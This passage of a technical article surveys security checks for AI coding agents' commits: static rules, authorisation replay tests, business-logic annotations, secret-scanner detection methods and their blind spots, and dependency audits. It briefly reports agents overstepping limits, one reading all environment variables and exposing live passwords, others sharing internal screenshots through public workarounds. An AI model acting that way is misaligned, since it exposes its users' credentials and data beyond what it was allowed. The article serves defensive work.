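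Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of project-specific rules, reported in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*. They studied OpenClaw, a program that runs a language-model agent on the user's computer and lets it use files, the command line and the network. They wrote 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries from 229 published OpenClaw advisories, then tested them on 217 later advisories, which they collected only after finishing the rules. Semgrep's recall rose from 21.7% to 66.8%, and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%.

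These figures probably overstate how many flaws the rules identified. Zhang and colleagues counted an advisory as detected if a tool reported anything in a file that the fix later changed, even if the report concerned a different problem. Rules that flag a lot of code therefore raise recall by this measure, whether or not their findings are correct. On the current version of OpenClaw, each tool with the new rules produced about 3,500 findings or more. The researchers checked 25 findings from each tool, and 3 of each 25 (12%) were correct.

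The paper's more useful result is the distinction between flaws that have a recognisable pattern in the code and flaws that depend on policy. For example, a program may open a file without checking for a symbolic link, which can redirect it to a different file. The dangerous operation and the missing check both have names that a rule can look for. Semgrep's standard rules detected none of the 15 advisories of this type, and the new rules detected 13. The second kind includes a list of forbidden commands that leaves one out. A tool can detect the omission only if it has been given the commands that should be on the list. For this type, the new rules raised Semgrep's recall only from 12.5% to 37.5%.

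Rules can catch some authorisation flaws, such as a function that never calls the project's permission check. The new queries raised CodeQL's recall on authorisation bypasses from 9% to 81%, though only by the generous measure described above. Zhang and colleagues still list these flaws among those that rules handle badly, because a rule can't determine whether the check that a function does call enforces the right policy.

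This suggests that a team can make its own policy easier to check by enforcing it in a pattern that a rule can recognise. The invoice service could keep all its invoice queries in one file, in functions that always take the company from the logged-in user. A simple rule could then forbid queries on the invoices table anywhere else. An agent that wrote a new query directly into a page would trigger the rule, and reviewers would only have to read one file closely to confirm that the ownership check was right. Reports that cover all companies would need their own functions in the same file.

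### Replaying a request as another user

A test that runs the application can skip most of this reasoning about code. It logs in as one user, requests another user's invoice, and checks the response. An ordinary scanner with a single account can't do this because it can't determine whether an invoice belongs to somebody else.

*AuthProbe* (Barach, 2026) describes an open-source tool that automates the test for use in CI. A 2025 incident at McHire, a recruitment chatbot platform, prompted the tool. Researchers there could read other applicants' chats and contact details by changing a number in a request. The flaw may have exposed up to 64 million records, though the vendor disputes the scale.

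AuthProbe needs at least two test accounts and the application's OpenAPI file, a machine-readable description of its routes. It first asks for the list of records as each user, say Alice and Bob, to learn which records each may see. It then fetches those records as their owners. Finally, it requests Bob's records while logged in as Alice, and Alice's while logged in as Bob. If r is the response when user a requests another user's record o, then

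leak(a, o) = r reports success, and r contains a record, and id(r) = id(o)

The last condition avoids a common false alarm, because some applications answer a forbidden request with a success code and an error message. AuthProbe also tries neighbouring numbers, repeats requests without logging in, and checks whether error messages reveal which records exist. If it finds a serious enough problem, it exits with an error code, so a team can make it a required check.

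Barach tested AuthProbe only on a small application written for the test and a corrected version of it. With three records per user, it found all six ways one user could read the other's records, and it reported nothing on the corrected version. The scan took about a tenth of a second with 50 records per user. These results show that the method works on a simple case, but not how often it would find flaws in real software.

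AuthProbe would probably catch the flaw in the invoice page if the two test accounts belong to different companies and the service has a page that lists invoices. Without such a list, the team has to give AuthProbe the invoice numbers. If the list showed everyone's invoices, AuthProbe would treat that access as permitted. It tests only reading, so it would also miss the token deletion that FLINT found.

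A team can write the same test by hand for the few types of record that matter most:

```python
def test_other_company_cannot_read_invoice(alice, bob):
    invoice = alice.create_invoice()
    response = bob.get(f"/invoices/{invoice.id}")
    assert response.status_code == 404
```

This test fails on the agent's code, which returns the invoice with status 200. The repaired query finds nothing for Bob, so the page also needs a line that turns an empty result into a 404. Unlike a static rule, the test doesn't depend on how the code enforces the policy, and it catches a missing check and a wrong one equally well. It needs a running application with a database, so it belongs in CI rather than in a pre-commit hook.

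### The negative quantity

The order form in the agent's commit has a different problem, which doesn't involve other users at all:

```python
def place_order(product, quantity):
    total = product.price * quantity
    charge(current_user, total)
```

A customer who orders −3 items at £20 each gets a total of −£60. This could fail harmlessly or credit the customer's account, depending on how the payment code handles negative amounts. The quantity is a valid integer, and the multiplication is correct. A general rule can't forbid negative quantities, because another application might use them to record returned goods.

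This is a business-logic flaw, meaning that the code works as written but breaks a rule of the business. Agents readily write such flaws, as Tenzai's test with negative orders showed. The agent's own tests may not catch them, because an agent that didn't think of negative quantities when it wrote the function may well not think of them when it writes the tests. A typical test orders three items, expects a total of £60 and passes. It runs every line of the function, so a test-coverage tool would report 100%.

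*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Kwon, 2026) makes the same argument about an AI model that reviews its own code, but doesn't measure the effect. Kwon did run Semgrep on four files from AI agent projects in which a human reviewer had found design defects, and Semgrep reported nothing. The test is very small, and some of the defects, such as a long list of hardcoded values, concerned maintainability more than security.

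A tool can detect a business-logic flaw if somebody states the rule. *Anota* (Wang, Görz and colleagues, 2025) lets developers state rules in short annotations in Python code. They can specify that a function may read files only in a certain folder, that a password must never reach a log, or that only an administrator may run certain code. A monitor reports any violation as the program runs. To trigger violations, the researchers combined Anota with a fuzzer, a program that tries large numbers of unexpected inputs.

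One of their examples is a function that blocks certain websites by name. A flaw in a standard Python library let an address with a leading space past the block. A static analyser can detect that the function opens a web address, but it has no information about which sites the developer meant to block. A fuzzer alone might try such an address, but it wouldn't report a problem because the program wouldn't crash. Anota can report the connection if an annotation forbids it.

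In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Anota with a fuzzer was more effective than the other bug-finding tools they ran on the same programs. It reproduced 43 known vulnerabilities and found 22 new ones. For the order form, a developer using Anota could add a line such as `EXECUTION.BLOCK(quantity < 1)` before the call to `charge`. An ordinary `if` statement that rejects the order would be just as short and would also protect the live service. The annotation is more useful for rules that apply in many places or are hard to check with a single condition. Both methods depend on somebody realising that the rule is needed.

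AI agents can try to work out such rules for themselves, but they often fail. In October 2026, Yang, Xu and colleagues tested six combinations of agent and model in *Discovery or Memorization?*, using 132 real business-logic flaws, many of which also involve authorisation. One flaw let a user of the log-management program Graylog create an access token for an administrator. The code checked whether users could create tokens for themselves, then created one for whoever the request named.

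The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, found the flaw in 23% of its attempts, each limited to 20 minutes and $5. The six combinations together found 63 of the 132 flaws. Access to the source code raised the average success rate from 11% to 18%. The benchmark counts only the flaw in the advisory, so an agent gets no credit for other real flaws it finds. The results may also be out of date for the newest models, since the provider's safeguards blocked every attempt with GPT-6 Astra.

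The most common reason for failure, in 35% of the unsuccessful attempts, was that the agent didn't identify which actions each user should be barred from. In a test on the code-hosting program Gitea, a collaborator with read-only access could download a release that its owner hadn't published yet. GPT-5.4 reported four other real defects, but didn't identify that the release was unpublished or that the collaborator shouldn't have access to it. The researchers also tested ten flaws that no agent had found, allowing more time (an hour, with $50 per attempt) and adding two newer models, but only 8 of 160 planned attempts succeeded.

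Yang, Xu and colleagues had removed program names and other identifying details to stop agents from recognising known vulnerabilities. When they restored the names for 20 of the vulnerabilities, the agents' success rate rose from 21% to 41%. A team's private application is more like the test without names, because a model can't have read about the application's past vulnerabilities.

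## How secret scanners recognise credentials, and which ones they miss

The payment key in the agent's settings file is easier to find than the missing ownership check. A scanner doesn't need to know what the invoice service does or who may use it, because the flaw is a piece of text, often with a recognisable form. Suppose the payment provider is Stripe. The settings file then contains a line like this, with most of the key left out here:

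```python
PAYMENT_KEY = "sk_live_..."
```

Scanners can recognise a key by its format, the randomness of its characters, the text around it, or a live call to the provider. Most combine several of these methods.

### Format, entropy, context and a live call

Stripe's live secret keys start with `sk_live_`, so a scanner can look for them with a regular expression, a formula that describes a set of strings. A simplified version is:

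```
sk_live_[0-9A-Za-z]{24,}
```

One format rule matches a fixed prefix followed by at least 24 letters or digits. Ordinary text almost never looks like that, so the rule raises few false alarms. This method works best when providers issue distinctive keys. GitHub changed the format of its own tokens and began working with other issuers to make theirs easier to identify. *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) describes an open-source scanner of the same name that has 134 format patterns. Patterns like these don't match keys from providers they don't cover.

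An entropy test can catch some of the unlisted keys. It measures how varied the characters in a string are, using Shannon entropy in bits per character:

H = −Σ p log2 p

The sum runs over the different characters in the string, and p is each character's share of the string's length. A random key scores high because it uses many characters about equally often. The scanner reports any string that scores above a threshold (3.5 by default in SecretSifter).

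The password "hunter2" has seven characters, all different, so p is 1/7 for each:

H = −7 × (1/7) × log2(1/7) = log2 7 ≈ 2.8

The password's score is below the threshold, so the test misses it. The test would also miss any other seven-character password, because a string of n characters can score at most log2 n. With a threshold of 3.5, the test can't report any string shorter than 12 characters.

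Harmless strings can score higher on an entropy test than real credentials. A file hash is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The SHA-1 hash of an empty file, `da39a3ee5e6b4b0d3255bfef95601890afd80709`, gives access to nothing, but it scores about 3.7 and the test would report it. Entropy also ignores the order of the characters, so the alphabet from a to z scores 4.7, more than any key made of hexadecimal digits, which can score at most 4.

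The surrounding code helps to distinguish keys from hashes. A long random string is more likely to be a secret if the code assigns it to `clientSecret` than if it follows the word `checksum`. SecretSifter has 52 rules that accept a value only if a keyword for the provider appears nearby. One of them covers keys for Azure API Management, a Microsoft gateway service. These keys are 32 hexadecimal digits long, like MD5 hashes, so their format alone can't identify them.

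A context rule can also catch "hunter2" by reporting any fixed text assigned to a variable called `password`, but it will then report placeholders such as "changeme" too. GitHub now also uses AI to find passwords in source code (Ticong, 2026, *GitHub AI Detects Passwords Hidden in Source Code*).

Finally, a scanner can send the key to the provider and see whether it works. If Stripe accepts a payment key, the key is certainly real and live. But a scanner can do this only for services it has a checker for, and it usually can't reach a database on a company's internal network. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), 46% of the secrets it rates as critical have no such checker. GitGuardian sells secret scanning, including ways to rank secrets without a live check, so it has an interest in showing that live checks aren't enough. Live calls also leave entries in the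 provider's logs and can set off alarms. SecretSifter, which is mainly for security testers, doesn't make them.

| String in the code | Format pattern | Entropy above 3.5 | Context | Live call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe key in `PAYMENT_KEY` | Matches | Yes, usually over 4 | Suspicious name | Stripe accepts it |
| "hunter2" in `DB_PASSWORD` | No match | No, 2.8 | Suspicious name | Only if the scanner can reach the database |
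| Empty file's hash in `checksum` | No match | Yes, 3.7 | Harmless name | No provider to ask |
| Azure API Management key | Same as an MD5 hash | Usually, about 3.6 on average | Needs a keyword nearby | Possible with the right checker |

### Missing a key with a known format

A regular expression often tests the characters next to a key as well as the key itself, so a rule can miss a key in one context that it would catch in another. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested this on Gitleaks, TruffleHog and Mishra's own scanner, GitHub Autopilot. Mishra generated fake keys from Autopilot's patterns, placed them in 12 contexts, such as a quoted assignment, a configuration file and a web address, and checked whether the right rule reported each key.

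The first trial seemed to show perfect detection because the test code stored every key in a variable called `SECRET`. Generic rules matched that name, which hid the failures of the specific rules. Mishra then switched to a neutral name.

In ten of the contexts, Autopilot's rules detected at least 99.76% of the keys. When a key ended in a hyphen, detection fell to 52.33%. That figure is an average over only the five of the 24 tested rules whose keys can end that way. The entropy test caught about half of the keys that these rules missed, but reported them at a lower severity, and the rest went undetected.

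All five rules end with `\b`, which requires a word boundary, the point where a letter, digit or underscore meets any other character. There is no word boundary between a final hyphen and a closing quotation mark, so the full key doesn't match. The scanner can usually drop the hyphen and report a shortened key if the rule allows varying lengths, but it finds nothing if the length is fixed. Keys for the email service SendGrid have a fixed length and 64 possible final characters, so Autopilot would miss about one in 64 of them.

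Mishra's first repair fixed this fault but stopped two of the rules from detecting keys followed by a hyphen. Mishra found the new fault only by running further tests on the repaired rules, and a second repair passed all of those tests.

Gitleaks had a different defect, which affected Stripe keys. Several of its rules match a key only if the next character is on a short list that includes quotation marks, white space and the semicolon. Commas, closing brackets and ampersands aren't on the list, so Gitleaks misses a key followed directly by one of them. Mishra found the list in Gitleaks' public configuration. The defect affected six of the nine key types that Gitleaks could detect in the test, including keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS).

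Mishra's example is a key passed directly to a function, as in `f(AKIA...)`. Python and JavaScript code would normally quote the key, so Gitleaks would find it. The defect probably matters more for web addresses such as `?key=...&page=2`, and for logs and unquoted lists. Gitleaks would report the line in the agent's settings file because a quotation mark follows the key. The test used Gitleaks 8.21.2, and later versions may have different rules.

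TruffleHog worked in every context, but its results depended on what else was in the file. In Mishra's test, which made no live calls, it found 67% of the keys it covers when each was alone in a file, 83% when a companion secret was present, and all of them when a file contained several credentials. In a realistic settings file, it found 83%. These differences are partly due to AWS credentials, which consist of an identifier and a secret. TruffleHog reported the identifier only if the secret was there too. That is reasonable, since the identifier can't give access to an account by itself, but a tool that looks for pairs could miss a credential whose two halves are in separate files.

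In the study's comparison, Autopilot found all ten key types, Gitleaks found eight or nine depending on how Mishra generated the keys, and TruffleHog found six. None of these differences in recall was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show which scanner is best. Because each scanner found either every sample of a key type or none, the effective sample size is ten key types, not the 400 keys in each test set.

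### Comparisons on real credentials

*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) provides older but independent figures for nine scanners, run on 818 public repositories that contained 15,084 hand-labelled secrets. Gitleaks had the highest recall, 88%, but its precision was only 46%. TruffleHog came third on recall with 52%. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, 75%, but its recall was not among the top three, so it found at most about half of the secrets.

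Overly general patterns and poor entropy tests caused most of the false alarms. Scanners missed secrets because of faulty patterns, missing rules and skipped file types.

The test set was built by searching for candidate secrets with 761 patterns and then labelling the matches. It excludes any secret that matched none of the patterns, so the recall figures are probably too high for unusual credentials. Only 150 of the secrets, about 1%, were passwords, so the figures are also weak evidence of how well the tools detect strings like "hunter2". All nine tools have changed since they were tested.

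A newer benchmark (Gorijala, 2026, *Secrets That Survive Everything*) tests scanners on the JavaScript files that web applications send to browsers. It contains 194 credentials from 113 applications at one organisation. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted most of them, a second language model checked its choices, and a human analyst reviewed the results and added 27 that Claude had missed.

| Scanner | Credentials found, of 194 | Recall | Precision |
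|---|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | 151 | 77.8% | 86.3% |
| TruffleHog | 71 | 36.6% | 89.9% |
| SecretFinder | 63 | 32.5% | 4.3% |
| JSluice | 62 | 32.0% | 41.1% |
| Titus | 40 | 20.6% | 78.4% |

Four other scanners found 12 or fewer credentials. None of the nine found the 27 credentials that the analyst had added. Because SecretFinder relies on general patterns without context, it raised 1,402 false alarms, many of them about file hashes and identifiers that build tools put into JavaScript.

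Gorijala wrote SecretSifter, and the mix of credentials favours it. The 194 credentials include 54 Azure API Management keys and 37 blocks of encrypted settings whose decryption key was in the same file. SecretSifter found all 91 of these and TruffleHog found none, which more than accounts for the difference of 80 between their totals. TruffleHog's failure to find any is hard to explain, because Gorijala had given it and three other scanners six extra rules, including patterns for both types.

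The extra rules did make a large difference to other credentials, raising TruffleHog's recall from 7.0% to 49.6% on a subset of 129. A team that uses an uncommon service can therefore gain a lot by writing a rule for that service's keys.

### Do coding agents leak more secrets?

GitGuardian, which scans public commits on GitHub, found 28.65 million new secrets in commits made during 2025, 34% more than the year before. Of the commits that named Claude Code as a co-author, 3.2% contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

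In August, Claude Code commits contained 31 secrets per 1,000, about 2.4 times the rate for human-only commits. By December, Claude Code's rate had fallen to 13, about the same as for humans. GitGuardian notes that the decline followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, and suggests that the model or the way people used it had improved.

These monthly figures don't fit the yearly one. If 3.2% of the year's commits contained a secret, at least one month must have had 32 or more secrets per 1,000 commits, but GitGuardian reports a peak of 31. The two results must come from different counts, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

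Even an exact figure would not show that Claude Code *causes* leaks. People may use it more often for tasks that involve keys, such as connecting an application to a payment provider. They may also use it more for new projects, which have no established way to store secrets. Many of its users may be new to programming, since 54% of GitHub's active public developers in 2025 had made their first commit that year.

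From April, Claude Code commits averaged about twice as many lines as human commits, so the number of secrets per line may have been similar.

A co-author label doesn't show who wrote the key. A person made the final commit and may have pasted in the key or ignored a warning. GitGuardian cautions against treating the gap as "a simple tool failure". Developers can also remove the label, which moves an agent's work into the comparison group.

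GitGuardian measured all of this with its own detector and did not publish the detector's recall. In 2025 the company added 105 detectors for specific services, many of them AI services. If Claude Code users also use more AI services than other people do, these detectors would find a larger share of their leaks than of other people's leaks.

### Places a commit scan doesn't reach

Scanners can't recognise a new service's keys until somebody writes a rule for them. GitGuardian found 1.28 million leaked keys for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024, including 113,000 for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It says keys from newer providers are more likely to get past GitHub's checks. If the agent had chosen a payment provider that launched last month, the scanner might have had to rely on only entropy and the name `PAYMENT_KEY`.

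Coding agents also bring their own configuration files, many of which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, and 2,117 of them still worked when it found them. This is partly because some official setup guides tell users to put a key, or a full database address including the password, directly in the file.

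Claude Code's saved permissions are another source of leaks. When a developer approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the approval in a settings file, which can then contain any password that was in the command. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets leaked this way in 1,994 public repositories. A secret scanner can read these files like any others, unless the team has excluded them as tool settings.

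Session transcripts and logs are harder to cover because a secret can leak there before anyone commits anything, and a pre-commit hook can't prevent that. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file. So it read all of the computer's environment variables, which often hold program settings, and exposed live passwords.

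*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines credential leaks in skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code for agents. A skill can contain a password in an ordinary English sentence, with no variable name for a scanner to match. Its code can also print a key to the screen, which adds the key to the text the model reads. According to the study, existing detectors don't cover these kinds of leak.

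Scanners that match text patterns also miss keys in screenshots unless they first extract the text from the image. Researchers at Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on GitHub, after coding agents had used public workarounds to share screenshots (Ticong, 2026, *AI Coding Agents Expose 13,000 Internal Images on GitHub*).

Build output can contain keys that were never in the repository. In many web projects, the source code contains only a placeholder such as `process.env.PAYMENT_KEY`, which the build tool replaces with the real value in the JavaScript that every visitor downloads. Gorijala identifies this as one of the main ways credentials reached the applications in the benchmark.

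The agent could make the same mistake while trying to fix the settings file. If it moved the payment key into an environment variable but used that variable in browser code, a scan of the repository would pass and every customer would receive the key. CI has to scan the built files to catch this. It is safer to keep the key on the server and have the browser send its payment requests there.

### Deleting a key doesn't revoke it

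Deleting the payment key in a later commit leaves it in the project's history. Even if the team erases it there, anyone who has already copied the key can use it until the team revokes it, which means telling Stripe to stop accepting it. The team then creates a new key and stores it somewhere safer.

Many teams don't disable a key after it leaks. For *Leaked and Still Live*, Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog, followed more than 22,000 working secrets on the code-hosting services GitLab and Bitbucket. When developers tried to fix a leak, most overwrote the file, deleted the repository or rewrote its history, none of which disables the key.

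As a result, many old keys still work. *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (Truffle Security, 2026) reports on a scan of a copy of 224 million public repositories from August 2025. Of the keys found, 543,699 still worked when researchers tested them in July 2026. Half had been public for more than two years, and the oldest dated from 2009. The copy contained only the latest version of each project's main branch, so the count leaves out keys that remained only in the history.

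In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that 64% still worked. It says this is because a key is hard to replace once a company has copied it into many build systems and programs, any of which might stop working when the key changes.

GitHub sends some leaked keys to the companies that issued them but doesn't require those companies to revoke them, so a key may still work after GitHub detects it.

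### Blocking a push or raising an alert

GitHub's push protection blocks a push if it detects a secret in it. If it detects the payment key, the team can remove the key from the commit before it reaches the shared repository. If a scanner only raises an alert once the key is on the server, the team has to assume that someone has already copied it. In a public repository, the key can be copied very quickly, and in a private one, every person and program with access can still read it.

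Blocking a push requires higher precision than raising an alert, so GitHub limited push protection to key types it could identify accurately, starting with 69 patterns. GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* later reported more than 200. Whoever pushes the code can still override the block.

GitHub has turned on push protection by default for public repositories since February 2024. According to Truffle Security, this roughly halved the rate at which the types of key that push protection recognises reach public code. But 51.8% of the working credentials the company found were of types that the default settings don't block, including 51,067 MongoDB database addresses that contain a password and 33,343 Google API keys.

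GitHub deliberately doesn't block the Google keys. A Google Maps key is meant to appear in a web page, but anyone who finds a Gemini key can use it to run up a bill. Both start with the same characters, so a format pattern can't distinguish them, and blocking every match would often stop legitimate code.

This exception affects agents' configuration files in particular. Among the working secrets GitGuardian found in MCP files, Google API keys were the most common type, at 19.2%, followed by PostgreSQL database addresses at 14%. Push protection lets both through by default. Organisations can turn on blocking for database addresses but must rely on alerts or another scanner for Google keys.

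The invoice service is probably in a private repository, where GitHub's default protection for public repositories doesn't apply. Its team would have to pay for GitHub's protection or run its own scanner in a pre-commit hook. Either could stop the agent's commit from reaching the server if it has a working rule for Stripe keys. If the team relies on a CI scan instead, the scan may still block the merge, but the key is already on the server and the team has to revoke it.

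## How dependency audits find known vulnerable versions

A dependency audit can easily find the remaining fault in the agent's commit, the outdated PDF library, once somebody has published the vulnerability. It only has to work out which version the project installs and look that version up in a database of advisories.

### From the manifest to a match

Suppose the library is called Paperpress. (The package names and version numbers in this example are fictional.) The agent's manifest contains this line:

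```
paperpress==2.3.1
```

Paperpress is a direct dependency because the project asks for it by name. It needs another package, which needs a third, and these are transitive dependencies. The package manager, the program that installs packages, picks versions that satisfy everyone's requirements and records them in the lock file. Simplified, the lock file looks like this:

```
paperpress 2.3.1   requires glyphbox >=1.5
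glyphbox   1.8.0   requires inflatekit >=0.9,<1.0
inflatekit 0.9.4
```

The audit searches the database for each name. An advisory usually gives the version that introduced the flaw and the version that fixed it, and it covers an installed version if

introduced ≤ version < fixed

| Package | Installed | Introduced | Fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperpress | 2.3.1 | 2.0.0 | 2.4.0 | Vulnerable |
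| Glyphbox | 1.8.0 | 1.2.0 | 1.7.3 | Already fixed |
| Inflatekit | 0.9.4 | 0.5.0 | 0.9.10 | Vulnerable |

The audit has to compare versions number by number. Version 0.9.4 comes before 0.9.10 because 4 is less than 10, although an alphabetical sort would reverse them.

To fix Paperpress, the team changes its version in the manifest to 2.4.0. Inflatekit is two levels further down and doesn't appear in the manifest. Glyphbox accepts any Inflatekit version from 0.9 up to, but not including, 1.0, so the team can regenerate the lock file with 0.9.10. If only version 1.0 had fixed the flaw, the team would have had to override Glyphbox's requirement or wait for a new Glyphbox release.

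An audit that reads only the manifest would miss Inflatekit, and it may miss direct dependencies too. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) tested Syft and Trivy, two tools that list a project's packages, on OpenAI's Gym library. The manifest named 15 packages, but each tool found only the 5 with an exact version. After the researchers generated a lock file, both tools found the same 32 packages.

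A lock file helps only if the tool can read it. The versions of Syft and Trivy in that study returned an empty list of packages for `package-lock.json`, the lock file of the JavaScript package manager npm. An audit of an empty list finds no vulnerabilities and passes, so a team should check how many packages its audit covered.

### Known vulnerable versions in agents' pull requests

In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues at Purdue University (2026) measured how often agents choose versions with known vulnerabilities, like Paperpress 2.3.1. They collected 117,062 dependency changes from pull requests in 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. For each package that a pull request added or updated, they checked whether an advisory for the chosen version was already public when the pull request opened.

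| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known vulnerable versions chosen | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of those with a patched version available | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Share of those that needed a major upgrade | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Fixes | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect (fixes minus vulnerable choices) | −98 | +1,316 |

A major upgrade, such as from version 1 to 2, may change functions the project relies on, so it can require further work. Agents may need these upgrades more often because they write version numbers they learned in training, which can be years out of date, but the study didn't test this explanation. Of the vulnerabilities people introduced, 23% were Critical, compared with 12% for agents.

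The two groups did different tasks, so the figures don't show that agents make worse choices than people would in the same situation. Agents' pull requests averaged fewer than two dependency changes each, while people's averaged nearly ten. People may have done more maintenance work meant to replace old versions, which would help explain their large positive net effect. The study also counted only packages in manifests, so it left out vulnerable transitive dependencies in both groups.

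It isn't clear how often agents add packages. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) used the same collection of agents' pull requests but found that only 1.3% added a new dependency, for a total of 2,128 packages. Singla and colleagues' percentages imply about 24,000 additions. Twist and Zhang covered fewer languages, and each team wrote its own code to read the manifests, but neither paper explains the gap. The 2.46% therefore depends partly on what counts as a change.

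Even so, known vulnerable versions are the agent errors that a conventional gate is best suited to catch. Singla and colleagues labelled the 924 choices using advisories that were public at the time, so an audit with the same data could have flagged them before the merge. The audit doesn't depend on the application's rules, such as who may open an invoice or whether a quantity can be negative. In most cases it can also name a safe version to install. For the other 13%, the team has to find another package, remove the feature or accept the risk. Checking versions against advisories offers no such protection against invented or malicious packages.

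### Flaws that no advisory covers yet

Paperpress 2.3.1 was vulnerable from the day of its release, but every audit passed it until an advisory appeared. Maintainers often release a fix before the advisory. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traced 832 vulnerabilities in Maven, the main package system for Java. Of the 593 with complete dates, about 82% had a fixed version before the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published the flaw. Maintainers fixed 43% of the 832 without any public reference to a vulnerability. Between the fix and the advisory, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw while audits still pass the old version.

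In the other 18% of cases, the NVD published the flaw before a fixed version was available. An audit could then raise an alert, but developers had to wait from a few days to more than four months for the fix.

Some audits also have to wait for GitHub staff to check advisories and match them to packages. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) measured the time from a patched release to the end of GitHub's review, for advisories published between June 2022 and August 2025. The median was 8 days. It was 2 days if the package's maintainers had written the advisory on GitHub and 28 days if it came from the NVD. One in ten took more than 266 days.

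The delays may have grown since then. The security vendor Aviatrix, citing GitHub, reports that GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, about five times its usual monthly number, and that reviews were taking longer. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* argues that skipping verification would create more false alarms and could do more harm than the delay.

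In April 2026, NIST, the US agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), decided to add details such as severity scores and affected products only for the most serious entries. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). An audit that depends on the NVD for those details may be unable to match the other entries to a project's dependencies.

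A passed audit can therefore go out of date without any change to the code. If the advisory for Paperpress appears a week after the merge, a check that runs only on pull requests won't raise an alert until somebody opens the next pull request. The team also needs a scheduled audit of the merged code, or a service like GitHub's Dependabot, which sends alerts when a new advisory affects a project's dependencies.

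Routine updates can bring in a fix before any advisory exists. In the Maven data, projects that had configured Dependabot to propose new versions adopted a fixed release after a median of 10.4 days, compared with 110.6 days for projects with no sign of Dependabot. Projects that configure Dependabot may be better maintained in other ways, so the tool may not explain the whole difference.

### Why audit tools disagree

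*A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (Mandl et al., 2026) compares five tools and services on the same list of exact package versions. It checks their results against 1,000 entries from OSV, a database that combines advisories from many sources, drawn equally from the package systems for Java, JavaScript, Python and .NET.

| Tool or service | OSV entries found, of 1,000 | Reports not in the reference |
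|---|---|---|
| Trivy | 961 | 326 |
| GitHub Advisory Database | 948 | 931 |
| OWASP Dependency-Track | 907 | 322 |
| Snyk | 902 | 496 |
| Sonatype OSS Index | 614 | 237 |

The ranking of the tools changed with the language. Dependency-Track found all 250 Java entries but only 172 of the 250 Python ones, and OSS Index found 79 of the 250 JavaScript entries. A team should therefore look at the results for its own package system.

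These figures measure agreement with OSV, which isn't a complete record of real flaws. A tool may be correct when it reports a flaw that isn't in the reference, and tools that use OSV's data have an advantage. The 1,000 entries contain only 189 distinct CVE numbers because many entries concern the same flaw in different package versions.

Giving every tool exact versions removed one large source of disagreement, which is working out what a project contains. Without exact versions, results can differ much more. In an earlier comparison cited by *Software Dark Matter* (2026), nine tools found between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies in the same application. In another, described in *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), Trivy reported 309,022 vulnerabilities and the scanner Grype reported 43,553 on the same 1,151 package inventories. But when Zhou and colleagues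 started from lock files, Trivy reported 5,555 and Grype 5,615.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from naming. The NVD traditionally lists a vendor and a product, while a lock file lists a package, and a tool may fail to match the two. Tools also differ in how they treat test releases. Version 2.4.0-beta of Paperpress counts as earlier than 2.4.0, so the formula marks it as vulnerable even if it already contains the fix. Some tools follow the formula, and others ignore test releases unless the advisory lists them.

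An advisory can list the wrong version range. If the Paperpress flaw dates from version 1.6.0 but the advisory starts at 2.0.0, a project on version 1.9 will pass the audit. If the advisory starts too early, the audit will flag versions that never had the flaw.

### Copied code and unlisted software

An audit identifies a package by its name, so it can miss the same code under another name. Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis*, using a renamed copy of part of the logging library Log4j. They described the copy in two standard inventory formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. Three of the four scanners reported the vulnerability only when an SPDX inventory explicitly linked the copy to the original. No scanner found it from a CycloneDX inventory, even when the inventory contained equivalent information.

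The test used a single package, but such copies are common. Rasheed and colleagues cite earlier work that found 419 vulnerable variants of one version of a Java package for reading JSON data. They expect AI code generators to make the problem worse by writing library code into a project to avoid a dependency, though they don't measure how often this happens. If the agent had copied the vulnerable Paperpress function into the invoice service, the manifest would contain no version to look up. A static analyser could still detect the flaw in the copied code if it had a rule for it.

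Software can also enter a project outside the package manager. For example, an agent might write a Dockerfile that downloads a PDF converter from a website. An audit of the manifest and lock file would miss the converter. Scanning the finished container may help, but *Software Dark Matter* cites measurements showing that common inventory tools also overlook manually installed software in containers.

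### Reachability analysis

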